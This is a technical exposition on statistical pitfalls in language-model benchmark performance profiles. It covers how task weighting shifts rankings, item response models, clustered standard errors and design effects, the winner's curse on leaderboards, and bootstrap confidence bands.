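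Suppose a suite consists of several groups of tasks, such as coding and reading. If group *g* contains a share *w<sub>g</sub>* of the tasks, the profile of the whole suite is a weighted sum of the group profiles:

$$\rho_A(\tau)=\sum_g w_g\,\rho_{A,g}(\tau),\qquad w_g=\frac{\text{number of tasks in group } g}{m}$$

The number of tasks within the tolerance is the sum of the numbers in each group. Choosing how many tasks of each kind to include therefore also sets how much each kind counts, even if nobody chooses weights explicitly.

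For example, at a tolerance of 1.1, model X might be within 10% of the best on 90% of coding tasks and 30% of reading tasks, and model Y on 60% of coding tasks and 70% of reading tasks.

| Share of coding tasks | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66 |

X leads in the first suite and Y in the second, although neither model has changed. X's lead shrinks by 0.7 points for each percentage point of the suite that shifts from coding to reading, and the two models tie when coding makes up four sevenths (about 57%) of the suite.

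If one model leads in every group and both models attempted the same tasks, no choice of weights can reverse their order. Missing results can reverse it. Suppose model Z is within 10% of the best on 80% of coding tasks and 20% of reading tasks, so it is worse than X at both. If 80% of Z's results are for coding and only 20% of X's are, Z's curve is at 0.68 and X's is at 0.42.

### One benchmark or 57 subjects

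What counts as a task also changes the weights. Suppose a suite contains MMLU and nine other benchmarks. Model X is within 10% of the best on MMLU and four of the others, and model Y is within 10% on seven of the others but not on MMLU. If each benchmark counts as one task, Y leads by 0.7 to 0.5.

Now suppose the analyst splits MMLU into its 57 subjects, and that X is near the best on 50 of them and Y on 30. The suite then has 66 tasks, MMLU's weight rises from 10% to 86%, and X leads by 0.82 to 0.56. If each subject instead gets one fifty-seventh of MMLU's original weight, Y leads again, by 0.75 to 0.49. This weighting lets the analyst include a benchmark's subjects as separate tasks without increasing the benchmark's total weight.

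Splitting a benchmark into smaller tasks can also change which model ranks best, because it favors specialists over all-round models. Suppose a benchmark has two equally large subjects. Model A scores 0.8 on both, B scores 0.9 and 0.5, and C scores 0.5 and 0.9. Before the split, A has the best overall accuracy and so a ratio of 1. After the split, A's ratio is 1.125 on each subject, so at τ = 1.1 it goes from full credit to none.

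The weight of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in an MMLU score depends on whether the average is over items, subjects or groups of subjects. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, count 3,153 items in 19 STEM subjects and 10,889 items in 38 other subjects. STEM has a weight of 22% in an average over items and 33% in an average over subjects. It would have a weight of 50% if the STEM subjects were treated as one task and the other subjects as a second.

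Paquin and Jain fitted separate STEM and non-STEM abilities to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, so the distinction makes little difference across the whole range of models, but it matters more among the best ones. The top 50 models by overall score leave out about 11 of the top 50 by STEM ability. Their conclusion that MMLU mainly measures factual recall is less secure, because they use non-STEM subjects as a stand-in for recall. They acknowledge that college biology requires a lot of recall and that formal logic requires chains of inference.

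*Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes shortening a suite so that, for every model and every rank *r*, the share of tasks on which the model ranks in the top *r* stays nearly the same. If there are no ties, a model's share of first places is the value of its profile at τ = 1, so a permitted error of 0.05 limits the change in that value to 0.05. The condition uses only ranks, so it gives no such guarantee at higher tolerances. It also compares the short suite only with the full one, so it does not test whether either represents the work people use models for.

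### Equal curves, different failures

Models can reach the same height while missing different tasks, as in the five-task cost example. Even their whole curves can be identical. In a suite with equal numbers of coding and reading tasks, this can happen if one model is near the best on all the coding tasks and far behind on all the reading tasks, and another is the reverse.

Real models with similar totals can differ almost this much. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the answers of 1,348 open-weight models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. A version of Phi-3-mini got 3,253 items right and a DeepSeek model got 3,239, but exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 items. If their successes had been unrelated, that number would have been about 2,830.

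Repeated runs might remove some of these disagreements, but the gaps on entire tasks are too large to come from variation between runs. Phi's accuracy was 92% on adjective order and 22% on geometric shapes, while DeepSeek's was 56% on both.

The simplest versions of item response theory have no room for such reversals, because a model with a higher ability has a better chance on every item. The latent space item response model (LSIRM) that Luo and colleagues used adds a position on a map for each model and each item:

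$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta_A+\beta_i-\lVert z_A-w_i\rVert$$

Here *p* is the chance that model *A* answers item *i* correctly, θ<sub>A</sub> is the model's general ability and β<sub>i</sub> is the item's easiness. The last term is the distance between the model's position *z<sub>A</sub>* and the item's position *w<sub>i</sub>*. Two models with the same general ability can do well on different items because their positions differ. The fitting procedure estimates all the positions from the right and wrong answers alone, without using task labels.

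The map revealed something that task labels would have missed. Within several tasks, items were close together when they had the same correct answer. The clearest case was Web of Lies, a set of 250 logic puzzles with yes/no answers:

| Model | Correct answer "yes" (122 items) | Correct answer "no" (128 items) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 100% | 0% | 48.8% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0% | 100% | 51.2% |
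| calme | 91.0% | 92.2% | 91.6% |

A model that answered "yes" to every Web of Lies puzzle would have the same results as BgGPT. If Web of Lies counts as one task, BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma have nearly equal ratios, 1.88 and 1.79, and the profile doesn't show that they fail in opposite ways. Splitting the task by correct answer would be worse, because BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma would each come first on one half, while calme, the only one of the three that seems able to solve the puzzles, would have a first-place share of zero. Splitting a task is useful only if each part still requires the skill being tested.

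Luo and colleagues also estimated how much particular correct answers contributed to each model's score, and removed that contribution. Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. The adjusted ranks aren't necessarily better. In a separate test with 17 models, a similar adjustment lowered the rank correlation with an alternative scoring method from 0.98 to 0.88. LSIRM is therefore more useful for finding groups of items to inspect than for producing a corrected ranking.

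### How much rankings disagree between benchmarks

The mix of tasks in a suite matters because benchmarks rank models differently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.51. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore put a pair of models in the same order about 75% of the time.

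Fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's training data before testing raised the average correlation to 0.74, or agreement on about 87% of pairs. A single underlying factor could then explain 85% of the variance in scores, up from 69%. Much of the original disagreement thus seems to come from how well each developer had prepared its model for a kind of test, rather than from lasting differences in aptitude. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model can therefore largely rely on one ranking, but the rankings still disagree about the models as released.

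Larger collections of published scores also contain a strong common factor. The research group Epoch AI found a median Spearman rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Spearman correlations tend to be higher than Kendall's for the same data, and some of these may be based on as few as five models scored on both benchmarks.

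In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first factor explains about half of the variance in benchmark scores. A second factor, which is only borderline significant, separates agent tasks from vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this second factor were all versions of Claude. A profile over a suite with many agent tasks would have favored those models over others of similar general capability.

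One general factor plus a few narrower ones also gives good predictions. Krumdick and colleagues write the log-odds of a correct answer as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_i\Bigl(\theta_A+\sum_d k_{id}\,\theta_{Ad}-\delta_i\Bigr)$$

where θ<sub>A</sub> is a general ability that helps on every item, the θ<sub>Ad</sub> are narrower abilities, and *k<sub>id</sub>* is the weight of narrower ability *d* on item *i*. The item's difficulty is δ<sub>i</sub>, and α<sub>i</sub> sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. After seeing a new model's answers to only 16 well-chosen items, they predicted its accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but two leading models may well be less than 7 points apart.

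### Diversity against stability

A suite of very different tasks covers more of what people want from a model, but its ranking is easier to change. Zhang and Hardt measured both diversity and sensitivity. Their diversity score is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and about 1 if the rankings are unrelated. For benchmarks that average scores, their sensitivity measure is the largest reordering they could cause by replacing some of the correct answers on each task with random ones. Such replacement brings the models' scores closer together without changing their expected order on the task.

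Across seven such benchmarks, diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96. The worst noise they found reversed the order of 11% of model pairs on GLUE, which had a diversity of 0.16, and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82. For eleven benchmarks that use mean win rate, they instead added weaker models and looked for changes in ranking among the top fifth. The correlation for these benchmarks was 0.61.

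This happens because adding noise to a task reduces its influence on the average, which amounts to changing its weight in the sum. The order of the models depends on those weights unless every task ranks them in the same order. Stability alone is a poor goal, because a suite made of one task copied a hundred times would be perfectly stable. The reorderings are worst cases found by a computer search, so they don't show what ordinary labeling errors would do.

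Zhang and Hardt did not test performance profiles, but the effect of noise on a profile is easy to calculate. Suppose a task keeps a share α of its correct answers and gets random ones for the rest. A model's expected accuracy changes from *a* to α*a* + (1 − α)*g*, where *g* is the accuracy of guessing. With four options and α = 0.1, accuracies of 0.80 and 0.60 become 0.305 and 0.285. The accuracy ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.07, which is within a tolerance of 1.1. First-place shares stay the same, and so does the ratio after correction for guessing:

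$$\frac{\alpha a^*+(1-\alpha)g-g}{\alpha a+(1-\alpha)g-g}=\frac{a^*-g}{a-g}$$

The correction therefore prevents this kind of noise from affecting any part of the profile, apart from chance variation. Even with the correction, a new model can change the best result on any task.

### Separate profiles and declared weights

The simplest remedy is to draw one profile per group. In the coding and reading example, two plots would show that X is better for coding and Y for reading. Separate profiles also help users who can send different kinds of task to different models. If 80% of the tasks are coding, using X for coding and Y for reading gives a profile height of 0.86 at τ = 1.1, compared with 0.78 for X alone.

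But each group has fewer tasks, so its curve has larger steps, and tasks with the same subject label may not be alike. In the study of 24 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two mathematics benchmarks was 0.56, lower than the average of 0.64 between mathematics and commonsense benchmarks. An analyst should check that the tasks in a group rank models similarly before drawing one curve for them.

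If readers need a single curve, the analyst can choose the group weights openly instead of letting the number of tasks in each group determine them. A company might weight each group by its share of the requests in the company's records. The analyst can also publish the weight at which the order changes. "X leads if coding is more than 57% of the work" is more useful to most readers than either of the two rankings. That threshold applies to only one tolerance, because the group profiles change with τ.

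### Difficulty scales

Item response theory offers a way to make tolerances comparable between tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the fact that many models had taken several of the benchmarks. They assume that the log-odds of model *A*'s score on benchmark *b* equal α<sub>b</sub>(*C<sub>A</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*), where *C<sub>A</sub>* is the model's capability and *D<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α<sub>b</sub> is steeper when the items are similar in difficulty. The gap in capability that would explain a gap in scores is then

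$$\frac{\ln(\text{odds ratio})}{\alpha_b}$$

Accuracies of 0.98 and 0.90 have an odds ratio of 5.44, which corresponds to 1.69 units if the slope is 1 and 0.42 units if it is 4. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year up to 2025, so 0.42 units was about nine months of progress. A profile could express its tolerance in these units, so that "within 0.2 units of the best" would mean much the same on an easy test and a hard one.

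The scale is least reliable for the hardest benchmarks, where few models score well and the method tends to overestimate their difficulty. It also assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which requires images. Such differences remain even when the scale puts results in common units.

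Difficulty scales can also show which difficulties a benchmark covers. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. Some benchmarks have no items across long stretches of this scale. On AIME24, a mathematics test with 30 problems, the longest such gap covers 18% of the scale. A model could improve at problems of that difficulty without any change in its score or its profile. Each benchmark has its own scale, so a difficulty of 0.5 on one is not comparable with 0.5 on another.

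### A table beside the curve

None of these remedies shows which tasks a model falls short on. Showing that requires a table with one row per task and one column per model, preferably with both raw scores and performance ratios. For a suite of 20 tasks, the table fits on a page. For thousands of items, the analyst can print accuracies by task and publish the individual right and wrong answers as a file. Luo and colleagues used such answers to trace the pattern in Web of Lies. A table also lets readers apply their own weights, remove tasks they don't care about and redraw the profile.

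### When one curve is enough

A single curve is the right summary if the suite resembles the intended use and the user has to choose one model for everything. Suppose 80% of a company's work is coding of the kind in the suite. Then the height of X's curve, 0.78, is a fair estimate of how often X will be near the best, and a separate profile for reading tasks wouldn't change the decision.

The match doesn't have to be perfect. Sun, Yu and colleagues proved a limit for the difference between two models' average scores. Let *D* be this difference on the benchmark and *D*′ the difference under the intended mix of difficulties. Let *W* be the average distance one would have to move items along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other, and let *L* be the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. Then

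$$|D-D'|\le L\,W$$

If the benchmark difference is larger than *LW*, the order of the models is the same under both mixes. For MATH-500, *W* is 0.164 when the intended mix is spread evenly over the scale, so with *L* = 0.5, a lead of more than 8.2 percentage points guarantees the same order. The theorem doesn't cover profiles or differences in subject matter, but the weighted sum allows a similar check. At 80% coding, X leads by 0.16 and stays ahead until the share of coding falls by about 23 points.

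One curve is also enough when separate curves for each group would look nearly the same. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examined 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, and a model's results in each subject followed its total score about as closely as they would if all the questions measured a single ability. Separate profiles for each subject would therefore add little besides noise. The result covers only multiple-choice questions without images, which make up about a fifth of the exam.

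## Noisy scores and items that are not independent

If testers had written different questions or run the models again, a performance profile would look somewhat different. The size of the difference depends on four things:

- A suite has a limited number of tasks, so the share of tasks within a tolerance is only an estimate.
- A model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next.
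- Some items form clusters, groups that models tend to pass or fail together, such as several questions about one text.
- The best score on each task is the highest in a pool of models, and some of those models may be nearly identical.

### The standard error of a curve's height

At a given tolerance, each task either counts toward a model's height or doesn't. Suppose the *m* tasks are independent draws from a large population of similar tasks, and the height is *h*. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed height and the height in the whole population, is then

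$$\text{SE}(h)=\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{m}}$$

At a height of 0.5, the standard error is 0.016 for 1,000 tasks, 0.066 for 57 and 0.139 for 13, the number in MLGym. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so with 13 tasks it covers more than half of the vertical axis.

For small suites, even this interval is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which the model's true accuracy was known. With 100 independent items, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

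The normal formula fails at the top of the plot, where the standard error is zero. Three MLGym models were within a factor of 3 of the best on all 13 tasks, and the formula would imply certainty that they would do the same on any similar task. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, which here runs from 0.77 to 1.

### Items that pass or fail together

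Dolan and Moré showed that a change on one task moves a curve by at most 1/*m* at any tolerance. If *k* tasks change together, the limit is *k*/*m*. Their test problems came in four versions per application, so a change to a solver could affect all four versions of an application at once. In their first case study, which had 44 problems, this could move the solver's curve by 4/44, or 9 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for a single problem.

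The same grouping increases the standard error. Suppose the tasks come in independent clusters of *k*, and φ is the correlation between any two results in the same cluster, where a result is 1 if the task is within the tolerance and 0 if it isn't. Each result has a variance of *h*(1 − *h*), and each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs in a cluster adds φ*h*(1 − *h*) to the variance of the cluster's total. Adding up the *m*/*k* clusters and dividing by *m*² gives

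$$\text{Var}(h)=\frac{1}{m^2}\cdot\frac{m}{k}\cdot k\,h(1-h)\bigl[1+(k-1)\varphi\bigr]=\frac{h(1-h)}{m}\bigl[1+(k-1)\varphi\bigr]$$

The expression in square brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective number of items, and the standard error grows by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

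For example, 1,000 items in clusters of 10 with a correlation of 0.3 within each cluster have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the effective number of items is about 270. At a profile height of 0.5, the standard error rises from 0.016 to 0.030. If the correlation were 1, each cluster would count as a single item.

When clusters differ in size and the correlation is positive, using the average size understates the error because large clusters contain more pairs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* treats the average as a reasonable approximation, but Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, uses the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. If half the clusters have 2 items and half have 18, the average is 10 but Noonan's figure is 16.4. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 5.6 instead of 3.7.

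### The effective number changes with the tolerance

The design effect uses the correlation between yes/no results at one tolerance, which can differ from the correlation between the scores. In an example from Noonan, items come in pairs. Half of the pairs have two identical scores, and the other half have mirror-image scores, such as 0.95 and 0.05. The two kinds of pair cancel out, so the correlation between scores is zero. But the yes/no results for being in the top tenth have a correlation of 4/9 within pairs, which raises the variance by 44%.

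The difference can also be large in real data. Noonan found that, in a collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and about 621 at the 95th percentile. A suite likewise has no single effective number of items, so an analyst has to calculate the error separately at each tolerance.

Noonan's theorem also covers horizontal readings of a curve, such as the tolerance at which a model reaches 75% of the tasks. It gives the variance of the share of the whole population that falls within that tolerance. But it assumes a continuous distribution, so it doesn't apply at τ = 1, where many tasks have exactly the same ratio.

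### Clustering in real benchmarks

Analysts don't have to assume equal clusters or a single correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For a profile, let *I<sub>t</sub>* be 1 if task *t* is within the tolerance and 0 otherwise. Miller's formula then becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}(h)=\frac1m\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{t\in c}(I_t-h)\Bigr)^2}$$

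The inner sum adds the deviations from the average within cluster *c*. Unrelated deviations mostly cancel, while deviations in the same direction produce a large sum, which the formula then squares.

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for the mean scores of Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in several languages. The last column of the table follows from the ratio of the two errors.

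| Test | Questions | Clusters | Simple error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

MGSM averages ten questions per cluster, and its standard errors imply a correlation of about 0.28, close to the 0.3 in the example above. The adjustment hardly matters on RACE-H.

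Benchmarks that generate many questions from a few sources can lose far more. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has 6,690 questions made from 118 maintenance rules, but its estimated effective sample size is about 130, or roughly one per rule. At an accuracy of 74%, using this smaller size widens the 95% interval from about ±1 point to ±7.6 points. The three best models were within one point of each other, and rule-level tests could not distinguish them.

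At the other extreme, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for correlation within prompts barely changed the standard errors in data from Arena, where users choose between two models' answers and rarely repeat a prompt.

Clustered standard errors also need enough clusters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gives about 50 as a common minimum, and the eleven COPS applications fall well short. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests in which a model's accuracy varied from one cluster to another. On small tests, both the simple and the clustered normal intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

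The simulation favors the Bayesian model, which used the same distributions that had generated the data. The simulated clustering was also strong. The correlation within a cluster is 1/(*d* + 1), where *d* is a random number with a median of 0.69, so a typical correlation is about 0.6. The Bayesian model's advantage may be smaller on a test like MGSM, but the warning about having few clusters still applies.

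### Clusters without labels

Clusters of prompts that share a passage or template are easy to identify, but other clusters may have no label. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) searched for clusters by comparing how models performed on different prompts. They tested 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks, with 1,005 to 1,221 prompts per benchmark. They also shuffled each model's results across the prompts to see what chance alone would produce.

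Ailem and colleagues found that performance was significantly correlated across prompts on all four benchmarks. When they grouped the prompts by these correlations and weighted them accordingly, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking.

Some of this correlation doesn't require clusters, because easy prompts resemble one another when nearly every model gets them right. Shuffling each model's results separately removes these differences in difficulty as well as any clusters. The changes in rank are better evidence that the models' order depends on the mix of prompts.

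Ailem and colleagues also drew 100,000 sets of random weights for the prompts. Accuracies changed by up to 10% on three benchmarks, and the two best models on ANLI, a test of logical inference, changed places in about half the draws. Statisticians call this method the Bayesian bootstrap, and it would produce about the same range of accuracies even if the prompts were independent. The experiment therefore mainly shows the effect of having only about 1,000 prompts.

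Similarly worded questions tended to have similar results only on a summarization benchmark. On ANLI, human notes on why a model had failed, for instance because it could not add numbers, predicted similar results better than wording did. Questions on unrelated topics can therefore form a cluster because they all require arithmetic, and an analyst who groups questions by wording would miss the cluster.

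### Repeated runs

Miller divides the variance of a mean score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from random variation in the answers. With *m* questions and *K* answers to each,

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean score})=\frac{1}{m}\left(V_{\text{questions}}+\frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

Collecting more answers to each question reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are collected.

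Counting every answer as a separate item is a serious mistake. Didenko and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between two actions in about 225 scenarios, and repeated each scenario 30 or 50 times at temperature 0, a setting that makes models answer almost identically each time. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but these were equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent answers. The loss is smaller when answers to the same prompt vary more. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name, answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

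### Why the best score is too high

The best observed score in a pool of models tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. Any one model's observed score is too high about as often as it is too low, but a model is more likely to come first when noise has raised its score.

Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 0.70 and take a test with 100 independent items. Each observed accuracy has a standard error of 0.046. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best score exceeds the true one by an average of

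$$\text{SE}\times M_n$$

where *M<sub>n</sub>* is the expected largest value among *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives this formula for a contest among bidders. For ten models, *M<sub>n</sub>* is 1.54, so the expected best score is about 0.77. Each model therefore appears about 10% behind the best on average, although all ten are equally good. By error ratio, they appear about 30% behind.

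In a profile over many such tasks, the ten curves would be at roughly 0.25 at τ = 1.05 and 0.5 at τ = 1.1. With the true accuracies, every curve would be at 1 from τ = 1. Adding tasks of the same size would not help, because the curves would still converge to the wrong values. Adding items to each task reduces the bias, and with 1,000 items the expected best score falls to 0.72. Comparing more models increases it, and with 100 equally accurate models and 100 items the expected best score is 0.81.

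The bias is smaller if the same items are hard for all the models, because an easy selection of items then raises all their scores. A correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores would lower the expected best score from 0.77 to 0.75. The bias also nearly disappears on tasks where one model is far ahead, since luck rarely determines which model comes first.

Noise distorts profiles most when they are computed over single items with a few runs each. If ten models each have a 70% chance of solving an item and try it four times, the chance that at least one of them succeeds every time is 94%. The best solve rate is then nearly always 1, and the average model looks about 40% worse than the best.

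Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the winner's curse on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, two of the 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%. The estimated bias was 0.9 points, and correcting for it lowers both scores to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated bias at first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

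Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks with replacement, 268 for SWE-bench Verified, and rank all the models again on each set. They draw fewer tasks than the full benchmark contains because the ordinary bootstrap can fail when models are tied. They measure how much the winner's score on each smaller set exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark, then scale the average excess down to the full number of tasks. To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the first-place model's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

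Unlike a leaderboard, which has one top score to correct, a profile has one for every task. The analyst can use a similar split within each task, choosing the best model on half of the items and using its score on the other half as the denominator. The model's luck on the first half then doesn't affect the denominator, but the ratios are noisier and some will be below 1. Dividing by a fixed reference instead of the best model avoids the need for this correction.

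### Near-copies of a model

Many pools contain several versions of one model. One model can also appear in several entries on SWE-bench Verified, because an entry can include the agent software around the model. The effect of these copies on first places depends on whether their scores are exactly equal.

In *GYROval*, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT made identical choices in all 214 scenarios for which they had usable answers, so the 20 names stood for 19 distinct systems. *GYROval* has no correct answers, but two models this similar would tie on every task of an ordinary benchmark. In a profile, both would get full credit for every first place they shared.

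If the copies' scores vary by chance, the copies split the first places instead. Raising the tolerance slightly restores the lost credit only if the noise is small. With 100 items per task, an accuracy of 0.70 and independent errors, each copy would score more than 5% below the other on nearly 30% of the tasks.

Each copy is also another chance at a lucky best score, which raises the ratios of all the other models. A developer who enters many variants can therefore lower rivals' curves without having a better model. One remedy is to allow only one entry per model family when computing the best scores, and to choose that entry before looking at the results.

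### How to draw bands and compare two models

Agarwal and colleagues draw their bands by resampling runs separately within each game. These bands show how much the curves would vary with new runs on the same games. For language models, the questions are usually also a sample, and a fuller procedure has six steps:

1. Decide which parts of the suite could have been different. If the tasks are MMLU's 57 subjects, keep the subjects and resample the questions within each one. If the tasks are individual questions, resample the questions themselves.
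2. Group related items by text, template, source or problem family before looking at the results.
3. Draw whole clusters with replacement until there are as many as in the original, and use the same clusters for every model. If there are several runs per item, resample these too, separately for each model.
4. Compute the scores again, then the best score on each task, the ratios and the curves.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.
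6. At each tolerance, mark the range that contains the middle 95% of a model's heights.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple mean, where a formula is enough. A profile is more complicated because a change in the best score on a task changes every model's ratio on that task. Keeping the original best scores when resampling would leave out this source of error.

The result is a pointwise band, with nominal 95% coverage at each tolerance separately, so the chance that the true curve leaves the band somewhere is higher than 5%. The bands are also too narrow when there are few runs. When Agarwal and colleagues tested similar intervals for summary scores, three runs per game were too few, while ten worked well.

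Resampling items or runs within tasks also adds noise to already noisy scores, which inflates the best scores a second time. The resampled curves therefore tend to be lower than the original. The gap between the original curve and the middle of the band is a rough estimate of the bias. The band is least reliable at τ = 1, where small differences between nearly tied scores determine which model counts as best on a task.

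Two models can differ reliably even when their bands overlap. Suppose A is within the tolerance on 120 of 200 independent tasks and B on 104, and both are within it on 90. A's lead is 0.08. Combining the two separate standard errors gives 0.050 for the difference, so the lead is only 1.6 standard errors. But only the 44 tasks on which the models differ matter to the comparison, and A is ahead on 30 of them. The standard error of the paired difference is 0.033, so the lead is about 2.4 standard errors. The bootstrap also accounts for the pairing if the analyst subtracts one curve from the other in every resample and draws a band around the difference.

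If two models' scores have equal variances, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a share equal to their correlation. (Miller's worked example says a third for a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives a half. The number of questions needed to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power then falls from his 969 to about 730.)

Pairing also changes the effect of clusters. In *Who Gets Named*, all the models answered the same prompts, so prompts that are hard for every model cancel out of the comparison. A design effect calculated from the separate scores would widen the interval when it should become narrower. But the differences between models can also be clustered, for example if A beats B on every question about some texts and loses on every question about others. In that case, the analyst still has to resample whole texts.

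*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that resamples whole clusters, tests paired differences and corrects for the number of comparisons. The library works on tables of per-item scores, so an analyst would have to add the steps to compute the ratios and curves.

The correction matters because ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. Chandrahas applied it to the published MMLU accuracies of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant. Those three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points on a test with 14,042 questions. Per-question scores were not public, so the calculation treated the questions as independent and could not use pairing. Pairing would probably make more of the gaps significant, while accounting for clustering could make fewer significant.

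### What resampling cannot repair

Resampling can only rearrange the results already collected. If an analyst treats questions as independent when they come in clusters of 10 with a correlation of 0.3 within each cluster, the bands will be about half as wide as they should be. One check is to group the questions in several plausible ways, such as by source, template and required skill, and publish the widest band, though this still misses any cluster that nobody has thought of.

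Resampling also can't correct a biased choice of tasks, because every resample has about the same mix of tasks as the original. Wrong answer keys and leaked questions carry over from one resample to the next. The bands don't cover changes to the prompts either, unless the testers ran more than one wording.

Fasano and colleagues propose a separate plot, the test set profile, to check after an experiment whether the problems are consistent and discriminate well between the solvers. The plot can reveal a weak test set, but even a set that separates the solvers clearly may have little in common with the problems users bring.
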